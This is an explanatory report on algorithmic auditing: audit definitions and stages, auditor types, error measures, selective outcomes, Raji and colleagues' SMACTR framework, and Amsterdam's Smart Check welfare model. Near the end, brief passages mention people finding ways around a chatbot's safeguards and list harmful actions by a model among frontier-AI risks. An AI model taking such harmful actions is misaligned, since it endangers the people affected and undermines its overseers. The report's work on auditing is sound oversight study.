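# Algorithmic auditing before and after deployment: what auditors can check at each stage

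## What an algorithmic audit is, and when it can take place

An algorithmic audit checks a specific automated system against stated expectations. People who did not build the system carry out the audit, so that someone can be held accountable for the findings. The system may be a formula that scores welfare applications, software that ranks job applicants, a social network's feed or a chatbot.

Algorithmic auditing grew out of older trades, especially accounting. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recall that corporate auditors in the 1950s worked "around the computer" and checked automated accounts by hand. Companies built proper controls into their accounting software only in the 1970s, after the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and a new US law on corrupt practices, and auditors then had to examine the software itself. Journalists and academics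 carried out the best-known early audits of AI, on systems already on sale or in use. Companies, cities and legislatures have since adopted the word "audit", with rather different meanings.

### The definition, part by part

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability.

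Independence here means that the auditors work separately from the team that engineered the system, even if both work for the same company. An identified target is a specific, named system, ideally one in real use. Auditors may sometimes test a substitute, as when those interested in the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software it uses. A model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not count. Articulated expectations are whatever the auditor compares the system with, from a list of general principles to a numerical threshold. Accountability means that the findings should inform a judgement with consequences, which excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract.

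This last condition is the least strict, because the definition allows the aim to be implicit. Birhane and colleagues searched computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and collected 341 academic audit studies, including commentary on auditing itself. Among the audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Whether a bias measurement counts as an audit therefore depends a good deal on how willing the reader is to infer an unstated aim.

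*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an early study, easily meets all four conditions. It tested three commercial products that classify the gender of a face in a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a balanced collection and ran it through each product, as any paying developer could have done. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

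*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, whose products the first audit had covered, had all released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did worse than these three, with Amazon's product misclassifying 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%. This is decent evidence that being publicly named led the companies to improve their products, though nobody had run the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had improved too. The audit also came late, after the IBM, Microsoft and Megvii products had all reached the market.

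### Audits, product tests and impact assessments

Much of the testing that engineers do resembles an audit, but Raji and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. A power plant can run reliably for years while polluting its surroundings, and an AI system can pass every engineering test of reliability and still fail the ethical standards its owner has declared. Who does the checking also matters, even though a product team and an outside auditor can use the same test script. When a product team examines its own work, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance".

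An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a wider reflection, usually conducted by the organisation itself, on what a deployment may do and the trade-offs behind it. An audit compares a product's actual behaviour with clear expectations, and may not cover downstream consequences.

Official usage blurs this line. Canada requires federal institutions to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they put an automated decision system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists it among the world's audit requirements, but it meets the definition above only if someone separate from the builders fills it in or checks the answers.

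### Whose expectations

An institution can set the standard for itself. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes a biopharmaceutical company that hired an outside auditor in 2021 to check whether its use of AI in drug development matched the ethics principles it had published. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) is a more detailed example, which guides the city's developers through choosing a definition of fairness and comparing a model's performance across demographic groups. Launch criteria and advertised accuracy figures are also self-imposed standards.

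External expectations come from somebody else. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) cites two legal ones. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "appropriate levels of accuracy". US employment law forbids selection procedures that disadvantage one group more than another, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the employer loses if a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. Users and affected people also have expectations that don't depend on a statute, such as the one behind *Gender Shades*, that a product should work about equally well on everybody's face.

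The obvious weakness of self-imposed standards is that the institution chooses the wording. Raji and colleagues concede the common criticism that AI principles are vague and offer little means of accountability, but they propose auditing against them because formal and universal standards are lacking. The phrase "appropriate levels of accuracy" is also imprecise. In both cases, someone has to turn the wording into a measurement before an audit can start, and that person has a lot of influence over the result.

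Some laws require a firm to keep a promise that it wrote itself. Other industries have long worked this way. American car makers must disclose their vehicles' fuel economy. They verify the figure internally, and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit it, as Cen and Alur note. The maker of a medical device states its "intended use", and US law then requires procedures to ensure that the design fits that statement. An auditor working under such a law can check whether the firm kept its promise, but may have no mandate to ask whether the promise was a good one. A firm also has a reason to word its promise vaguely if it expects a regulator to enforce it.

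### The stages

A system passes through several stages, and each leaves different things for an auditor to examine.

| Stage | What an auditor can examine | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The stated purpose, the choice of what to predict, planning documents | *Ex ante* |
| Data and training | Datasets and their labels, the goal the model learns to pursue, training records | *Ex ante* |
| Testing before release | The finished model's outputs on chosen inputs | *Ex ante* |
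| Pilot | Outputs on real cases, how staff respond, the first consequences | *In media res* |
| Full use | Logs, decisions, complaints, outcomes over months or years | *Ex post* |
| Change or retirement | Differences between versions, surviving records, whatever replaces the system | *Ex post* for the old version, *ex ante* for the new |

The Latin terms come from Birhane and colleagues. *Ex ante* means before deployment, and *ex post* means after widespread adoption. *In media res* means the period when developers redesign a system and put it back into restricted use. Deployment begins when a system's outputs start to affect real people or decisions. This includes the pilot, because a person wrongly singled out in a pilot bears the same consequences as someone wrongly singled out after the full launch.

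According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and monitoring and market surveillance afterwards. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

An early audit can't observe how people will respond to an algorithm. Around 2017, an objective function in Facebook's news feed (a formula that determines what a ranking algorithm favours) gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. But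 an auditor in 2017 would have seen only the weighting and would have had to guess how millions of users would respond to it.

Cen and Alur themselves speak of prospective and retrospective audits. Diakopoulos, drawing on their work, puts the distinction as one between tests that reflect expected use and evaluation of a system's actual past behaviour. It does not quite coincide with the calendar. A prospective audit in Cen and Alur's sense can also feed hypothetical cases to a system that has been running for years, to see how it would cope with an emergency that has not yet happened. So an auditor of a deployed system can use both kinds of evidence, while an auditor who comes before deployment has only the first. (When lawmakers write the rule and when somebody checks the system against it are separate questions again.)

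### What the audit covers and what the auditor may see

Two audits of the same system can reach different verdicts because they examine different things. An audit may cover only the data. After one such audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection used to train image software, its makers withdrew it. Other audits cover a model, or the whole product around it, including screens and settings. An audit can also examine the organisation, including who approved what and on what information. Birhane and colleagues call the widest kind an ecosystem audit, which looks at the communities and surroundings a system affects, often through interviews and workshops. Only about 15 of the 341 studies they reviewed were this broad.

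Birhane and colleagues found that audits with a specific target and specific demands tended to have more effect than broader ones. As a cautionary example, they cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. Critics found the audit too high-level to support any particular demand for a remedy. Birhane and colleagues also accept that an audit's scope can be so narrow that it hides larger problems.

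An audit's scope has to match the auditor's access, meaning what the auditor may look at or use. Cen and Alur describe four kinds of access. Training data can reveal that a group is scarce or missing, and the training procedure shows what objective the developers set for the model. The model's "skeleton", its structure without the learned numbers, shows how the parts fit together. When X (formerly Twitter) published the skeleton of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. These three kinds of access are not enough to determine how the finished system behaves, because the same data, procedure or structure can produce many different models. Only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem.

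Access to the trained model also varies in degree. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the model. Access to the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, lets the auditor inspect every component. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels of output access: yes/no decisions alone, the scores behind them, and the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into scores.

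Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum for every auditor because it exposes no trade secrets, the same procedure works on many systems, and the evidence concerns the actual system. But a developer might supply a different version from the deployed one, or real users might send inputs that no auditor thought of. Cen and Alur themselves list whether audit evidence reflects the deployed system as an open concern, so their earlier claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice is too strong. Black-box tests also reveal nothing about the developers' intentions or how carefully they worked, so an auditor needs records and conversations with staff to assess these. Some questions call for access to the weights. Diakopoulos points out that having the model helps an auditor find out whether further training would remove a chatbot's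 safeguards.

### Who the auditor is

Authors agree that the auditor's relationship to the audited institution matters, but they use different terms for it. Raji and colleagues (2020), who proposed a five-stage framework for use inside companies, used "internal auditors" to mean employees. Birhane and colleagues count anyone under contract to the audited institution as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom large platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people in the field, instead uses the terms first-, second- and third-party.

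| Source | Employee | Hired firm | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues, 2020 | Internal | No separate term | External |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | Internal | External |
| Cen and Alur | Internal | External | Third-party |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| Raji and colleagues, 2022 | First party | Third party | Third-party oversight, by convention not an audit |

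A consultancy that a company pays to audit it is thus internal, external, second-party or third-party, depending on which source defines the terms. People have disputed these labels. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an audit of its own product, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. The company then advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", and many researchers from the conference where the paper appeared objected in an open letter.

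This report names auditors by their relationship to the institution they audit. An in-house auditor is an employee of the institution who is not on the team that built the system. A contracted auditor is an outside firm or body working under an agreement with the institution. An outside auditor has no such agreement, and may be a journalist, a researcher, a campaign group or a public body. The relationship largely determines what the auditor can see and publish. In-house auditors can examine a system before anyone else, and sometimes stop it. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. In-house findings usually stay inside the institution, however. Contracted auditors depend on the terms they sign. HireVue, for example, put its final audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Outside auditors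 have little access but can publish whatever they find, at some risk of retaliation.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's goals, target, design, scope and communication seem to matter more than its timing or type of auditor in determining whether it has consequences. But they worked from published material, and companies rarely publish what their in-house auditors find, so the study's evidence would seldom include a system that such an auditor quietly stopped.

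### Counting the errors

Many audited systems make a yes/no prediction, such as whether a welfare application deserves investigation. Such a prediction has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a case the system correctly flags, and a false positive (FP) is a case it wrongly flags. A true negative (TN) is a case it correctly leaves unflagged, and a false negative (FN) is a case it should have flagged but did not.

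Auditors combine these counts into measures that sound alike but can give conflicting results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes figures for the first version of a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share did the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
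| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Of the people the model flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Of everyone in the group, what share did the model flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first and third measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the second. These results are consistent because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that this proportion was about 53% among Dutch applicants and 40% among the others. When two groups differ in this proportion, a model cannot give them both equal false positive rates and equal false positive shares unless it makes no false positives. An expectation such as "the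 model should treat groups equally" is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses a measure.

Chance comes into it too, and Cen and Alur deal with it by treating an audit as a statistical test. Write f for the system and g(f) for the amount by which it exceeds what the expectation allows, so that it complies when g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose the expectation is that a model should flag two groups at rates no more than η apart. Then

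g(f) = |rate₁ − rate₂| − η.

The Amsterdam model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. If the tolerance η is five percentage points, g(f) is 18.46 − 5 = 13.46 points, which is a breach if the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

The threshold for reporting a breach depends on what the auditor presumes. An auditor who presumes compliance will report a breach only on strong evidence, which gives the firm a reason to hand over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the firm has to provide evidence that it complies. Cen and Alur add that such a test can yield significant evidence against its starting presumption but never for it. An auditor who presumes compliance and finds no breach has therefore not proved that the system complies.

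### Unseen outcomes and unfamiliar cases

All of these formulas require the right answer for every case, which is often unknown. If a judge refuses bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have offended while free, and if a bank refuses a loan, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is called the problem of selective outcomes, or "selective labels" in the technical literature, because the truth is known only for cases that somebody chose to release, fund or investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in symbols. The quantity of interest is P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of an outcome Y for a person with characteristics X, but the records yield only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among people about whom a human had already made a particular decision D.

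Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures from the observed cases may overstate a system's real accuracy where it matters most, and that a firm's documents under the AI Act could repeat the error. An auditor can assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to investigate was unrelated to the truth. This assumption is convenient but often doubtful. The auditor can instead assume nothing and report a range of possible values, which may be wide.

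Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and the cases it meets in use, and it is a problem for any buyer who relies on a vendor's test results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points to a widely used hospital model from the software company Epic, which is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the model on hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. This result alone does not show whether the cause was distribution shift or a model that was weak to begin with. To find out, an auditor needs data both from where the developers tested the system and from where it is in use.

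## An in-house audit before launch: the framework from Google and the Partnership on AI

The case for auditing an AI system before release goes back largely to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who in 2020 proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own products during development. Raji, one of the two lead authors, worked on the paper as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. The other eight authors worked at Google. The paper demonstrates the procedure on an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients, and contains no audit of a real product.

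### Why audit during development

The framework places the audit before launch because outside auditors usually examine a system afterward, when it has already affected people. By then the developers may be unable to trace a fault to its cause, because a trained model blends many sources of data, and a change to one part tends to change how everything else behaves.

In-house auditors can also examine more than outside auditors, who usually have only black-box access. Companies keep their training data and intermediate models (versions produced during development) as trade secrets, but an employee can examine both and ask the engineers about their choices. When the product works badly for some group of people, an in-house auditor can therefore connect the failure with a particular dataset or decision. Before launch, the team may still have time to fix it, and management can still drop the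 product.

Raji and colleagues admit that a proper audit is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of how most AI teams work. They argue that the slow pace is necessary when the stakes are high, and they think a fixed procedure makes people more willing to accept the findings. As evidence, they cite surveys in several countries suggesting that companies respect a tax audit more, and are more willing to pay their full taxes, when the auditors follow a set method.

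The point about timing is hard to dispute, but the one about access is weaker, because a company can show an outsider the same files under a contract and can withhold them from its own staff.

### From the first plan to the paperwork

The procedure's five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and their initials give the framework its name, SMACTR. Artifacts are documents and other records. Company X has adopted five principles, on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

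| Stage | What the auditors write | What the product and engineering teams write |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | An ethical review of the intended use, and an assessment of its social impact | A statement of the principles that apply, and a document setting out what the product must do |
| Mapping | A list of who is involved, and notes from interviews | Records of how they developed this and earlier versions |
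| Artifact collection | A checklist of the documents they need | Descriptions of the datasets and models |
| Testing | Test results, and a chart of ethical risks | Nothing new |
| Reflection | A final risk analysis and a summary report | A plan for fixing problems, jointly with the auditors |

During scoping, the auditors read the plans and barely examine the system itself. They list the intended uses, look for similar existing products, and ask whom the product might affect and how. Raji and colleagues want an ethics board to review each project, as happens in biomedical research. The board should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that the engineers all share. The two clients' risks already differ greatly at this stage, since a photo booth will probably at worst annoy or exclude a customer, whereas a screening tool that fails may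 contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who made which decision by interviewing people close to the development work and reading the surviving records. Interviews matter because sensible choices by separate teams can cause trouble in combination, and because some choices that look technical depend on values. One example is how many false positives to accept to avoid a false negative, which can't be settled by measuring the model. With the screening tool, false positives overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a false negative may leave a child in danger. With the photo booth, the auditors would notice that autistic people, and people from cultures with different smiling habits, may not produce the kind of smile that triggers the camera.

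Next the auditors gather the project's documents and tick them off against the checklist. Different teams may hold some of the documents, and others may not exist. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or write it themselves. The checklist should ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, since yes/no questions encourage box-ticking. For data, the auditors look for a datasheet, which explains how a dataset was collected, whether it concerns people, and what it is suitable for. A model card is a similar document that describes a model's intended uses, how it was tested, and how well it performs for different groups of people.

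*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which shares five authors with the framework, includes a card for a smile detector. Raji and colleagues reuse that card for the photo booth. The detector wrongly classified many older men as smiling, and it missed real smiles more often among men than among women. The card rules out using the detector to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs went by physical appearance alone. It contains no results by skin type, because the test photographs had no skin-type labels.

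The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Raji and colleagues took figures for the datasheet from *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), an IBM study which found that 58.1% of the faces in CelebA were female and 77.8% belonged to people aged about 45 or under. The study classed 85.8% of the faces as lighter-skinned and 14.2% as darker-skinned, but the framework paper swaps these two figures. An engineer who relied on the misprint would look for more photographs of lighter-skinned people and make the imbalance worse. An auditor whose checklist covered only whether the datasheet exists would miss the error.

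### Failure analysis and testing

The auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) during mapping and revise it until the end of the audit. Engineers have used the method on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe it in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), the analyst lists everything a system has to do and works out how each function could fail. The analyst then considers the effect and the cause of each failure, and whether existing controls would catch it, and scores all three from 1 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

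risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection.

The failures with the highest numbers get attention first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the third score as rising with the likelihood of detection. The formula would then rank an easily caught failure above a hidden one, so the scale has to run the other way.)

A simpler version leaves out detection. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a chapter in a Northwestern University textbook, applies it to a baby monitor. A manufacturing defect that breaks the plastic housing gets 3 for severity and 1 for frequency, for a score of 3. The remedy is to inspect the housings before packaging. Raji and colleagues also combine severity and likelihood in their chart of ethical risks, but they rate each risk only as high, mid or low.

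Three failures of the photo booth might look like this. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Possible failure | Likely cause | Severity (1–10) | Likelihood (1–10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera does not respond to some customers' smiles | Too few similar faces in the training photographs | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Somebody steals stored photographs of customers | The company keeps the images for longer than it needs them | 9 | 2 | 18 |
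| The camera takes a picture of a customer who is not smiling | The model makes this mistake often with older men | 2 | 7 | 14 |

The ranking depends heavily on who does the scoring. A team that thinks about the average customer might give the first failure a severity of 2, because a missed photograph is a small nuisance. The score would then be 12, and the failure would drop from first place to last. Practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed raised the same problem, asking how to balance the company's interests against those of users or society. Adding difficulty of detection would move the failure back up, because when the camera ignores a customer, the company has no photograph to review.

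Likelihood is even harder to estimate. A manufacturer can count broken housings, but one researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with social and ethical concerns, you can't say whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

Testing should supply some of the missing numbers. The auditors start with the highest-ranked failures and use adversarial testing, choosing inputs that seem likely to make the system fail. For the photo booth, they might alter pictures in ways that confuse the detector. For the screening tool, they might run a range of profiles and check whether details that correlate with race or poverty change the result. They then revise the analysis, and Raji and colleagues propose estimating the likelihood of each failure from how often it occurred in these tests. That step is doubtful because the testers picked the inputs in order to cause failures. A detector that fails on 40 of 100 hand-picked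 photographs may fail on far fewer customers. Adversarial tests can show that a failure is possible, but to learn how common it will be, the auditors need a sample that resembles the people who will use the booth.

### Two clients, two decisions

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare their findings with the company's principles and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the remaining risks. For the photo booth, the engineers could retrain the model with more photographs of under-represented groups. The smile trigger could stay off until the customer gives permission on the screen, and a notice could explain how the company stores the pictures. The client could treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph and make no claim about the customer's mood. With these changes, Company X could go ahead.

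Most of these changes don't alter the model. Customers who dislike the smile trigger, or whose smiles it misses, lose little if the booth also has an ordinary button.

The screening tool offers no such easy way out. Both kinds of error do serious harm, and if the engineers move the threshold for an alarm so as to reduce one kind, they get more of the other. The tool also uses sensitive data about children, which puts the privacy principle at risk. Raji and colleagues conclude that Company X may delay the project or even cancel it. Before going any further, the company would have to ask whether the use is ethical at all, and whether the team is capable of putting the necessary safeguards in place. (Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, went ahead with a real tool of this kind.)

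The main reasons for cancelling the project were visible during scoping and mapping, before anyone had tested a model. This supports the argument for auditing early. It also makes the example rather easy, because a careful reader of the project proposal could have reached the same conclusion without the last three stages.

Raji and colleagues also warn that the designers' idea of a system often differs from the users', and they want auditors to anticipate foreseeable misuse. Auditors can only partly do this before launch. Social workers might come to defer to the screening tool or ignore it, and auditors couldn't determine which from documents written before the launch.

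### What the framework leaves to the company

The auditors judge the company by a standard that the company supplies. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that published principles were a useful starting point but too abstract to show which groups to put first. Failure analysis does not solve this problem, because it takes the product's purpose for granted. For example, it might make software that classifies people's gender slightly safer, but it cannot address the objection that nobody should automate this judgement. That objection can come up in the ethical review during scoping, but only if one of the company's principles covers it.

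The framework also has no pass mark. If the smile detector works less well for one group than for another, auditors have no standard for how close to equal it must get before launch. Raji and colleagues raise this problem. They note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and they hope similar thresholds will be developed for ethics. Until then, two auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the launch. Either way, the auditors only inform the decision. Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company should choose which products to audit, so a company could follow every stage faithfully and still never audit its riskiest product.

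Another difficulty is that the auditors work for the company. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They respond in part that in-house audits complement outside ones by producing records that outsiders can use. These records go into an "algorithmic design history file", from which a reader should be able to reconstruct the key decisions. The idea comes from medical devices, whose makers must document every stage of development in such a file and update its risk assessment as new hazards appear.

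This answer works only if outsiders get to see the file. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process auditable, whereas Company X could keep its file private. In-house findings usually stay private, and *Can AI be Auditable?* gives this as one reason outsiders do not find such audits credible. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries who work in or around private-sector AI ethics auditing. The audits these people described tended to lack external reporting and robust involvement of the people affected. The study also found that auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected other principles. Even a published record may mislead, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it.

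### In-house audits in practice

Many parts of the framework have since become ordinary work in large companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some had discovered a bias by accident. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe set procedures, internal audits of how transparent a model is, and staff whose performance targets include good documentation.

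The same review lists many problems. Teams document their work to different standards, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. New versions of a model appear faster than teams can update the records, and some practitioners fear that paperwork is being done for its own sake. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues also note that most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. So although the review is good evidence that in-house procedures have spread, it offers only weak support for the claim that they have improved products.

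*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four practitioners who work at or with one e-commerce platform. Between them, they choose which risks to test, run safety tests before release, and grade the severity of failures against the company's policy. One tracks the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. These jobs correspond quite closely to the framework's scoping, testing and reflection stages, although four interviews about one platform are far too few to generalise from.

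Internal reviewers may not be able to stop a launch. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022, and those at four of the companies described formal ethics reviews. Some practitioners warned that adoption is uneven where teams can choose whether to take part. Reviewers did not always have the authority to act on what they found, and they had to persuade product teams whose managers rewarded launches.

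More recent surveys suggest that the pressure to launch persists. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports a survey by the US arm of EY, an accounting and consulting firm, in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy faster. EY has an interest in the result because it sells help with governance, but respondents had little reason to invent an embarrassing admission. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, adds that most organisations have a policy on AI but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors often find the errors, but only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. By then, an in-house audit has lost its timing advantage, which was the main argument for it.

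*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) weighs different ways that companies building the most advanced general-purpose models could set up the kind of audit department that banks and listed firms already have. The head of the department would report directly to the board. This would give the auditors more independence than they have in the 2020 framework, where Company X's auditors present their findings to management and the product team. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues nevertheless found little evidence that anyone was checking whether these companies complied with their own safety frameworks.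 The existing checks mostly covered particular model capabilities and information security.

Gomez and colleagues also question how much an in-house auditor should see. Access to code, logs and technical systems improves an audit, but every additional person with access makes a leak more likely. They describe ways to limit this risk, such as giving auditors different levels of access or letting them read the most sensitive material only in a secure room.

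Findings about who may approve a release stay useful longer than findings about a model's behaviour, which go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards and the company replaces the model. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an audit department on an annual cycle would miss most of them. A company's staff may also use a powerful model before the public can, and Gomez and colleagues count misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by the model among the dangers of this period. An audit timed for the public launch would come too late to prevent them.

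## From training data to pilot: Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Raji and colleagues demonstrated their framework on invented clients. Amsterdam took a real system, Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), through many of the same steps and then let journalists check the results. The algorithm picked out welfare applications for investigation. City staff began designing it in 2019, tested it on old applications in 2022 and used it on new ones in 2023. The alderman in charge of social affairs stopped it in November 2023.

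### The city's aims and the welfare recipients' objections

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. This can delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city policy adviser supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

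The city wanted an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first selection. In internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, it set four aims: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

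Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

In late 2021 the Smart Check team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. It also objected that the city was processing a lot of personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and that nobody exercised democratic control over such algorithms. The council wrote that only about 3% of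 applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, a consulting firm it had hired, all approved it. But removing variables addressed only part of the council's advice. If profiling every applicant to find a few bad applications is disproportionate, reducing the bias does not make it proportionate.

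Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot for the city, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". Surveys suggest that such distrust is not unique to Amsterdam. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes how more than 3,200 people in the US and UK chose between a slow human decision on a benefit claim and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when paid for accurate guesses. City staff who judge what applicants will find acceptable could easily make the same mistake.

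### Training on past investigations

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

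None of the 15 variables recorded gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The City of Amsterdam's fairness handbook warns that such precautions often fail. It gives the example of a school that removes nationality from its admissions model but keeps the postal code, and still admits hardly any foreign applicants.

Past investigations were also an unrepresentative sample to learn from. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of cases in their ordinary work. The records covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate, which is the problem of selective outcomes. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively. A test against such labels measures how often the model agrees with investigators, who may be wrong more often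 about some groups than others. An auditor could have found all these problems in the project's documents before anybody ran the model.

### A trial without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the finished model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with an algorithm. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. By this measure, the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' habits.

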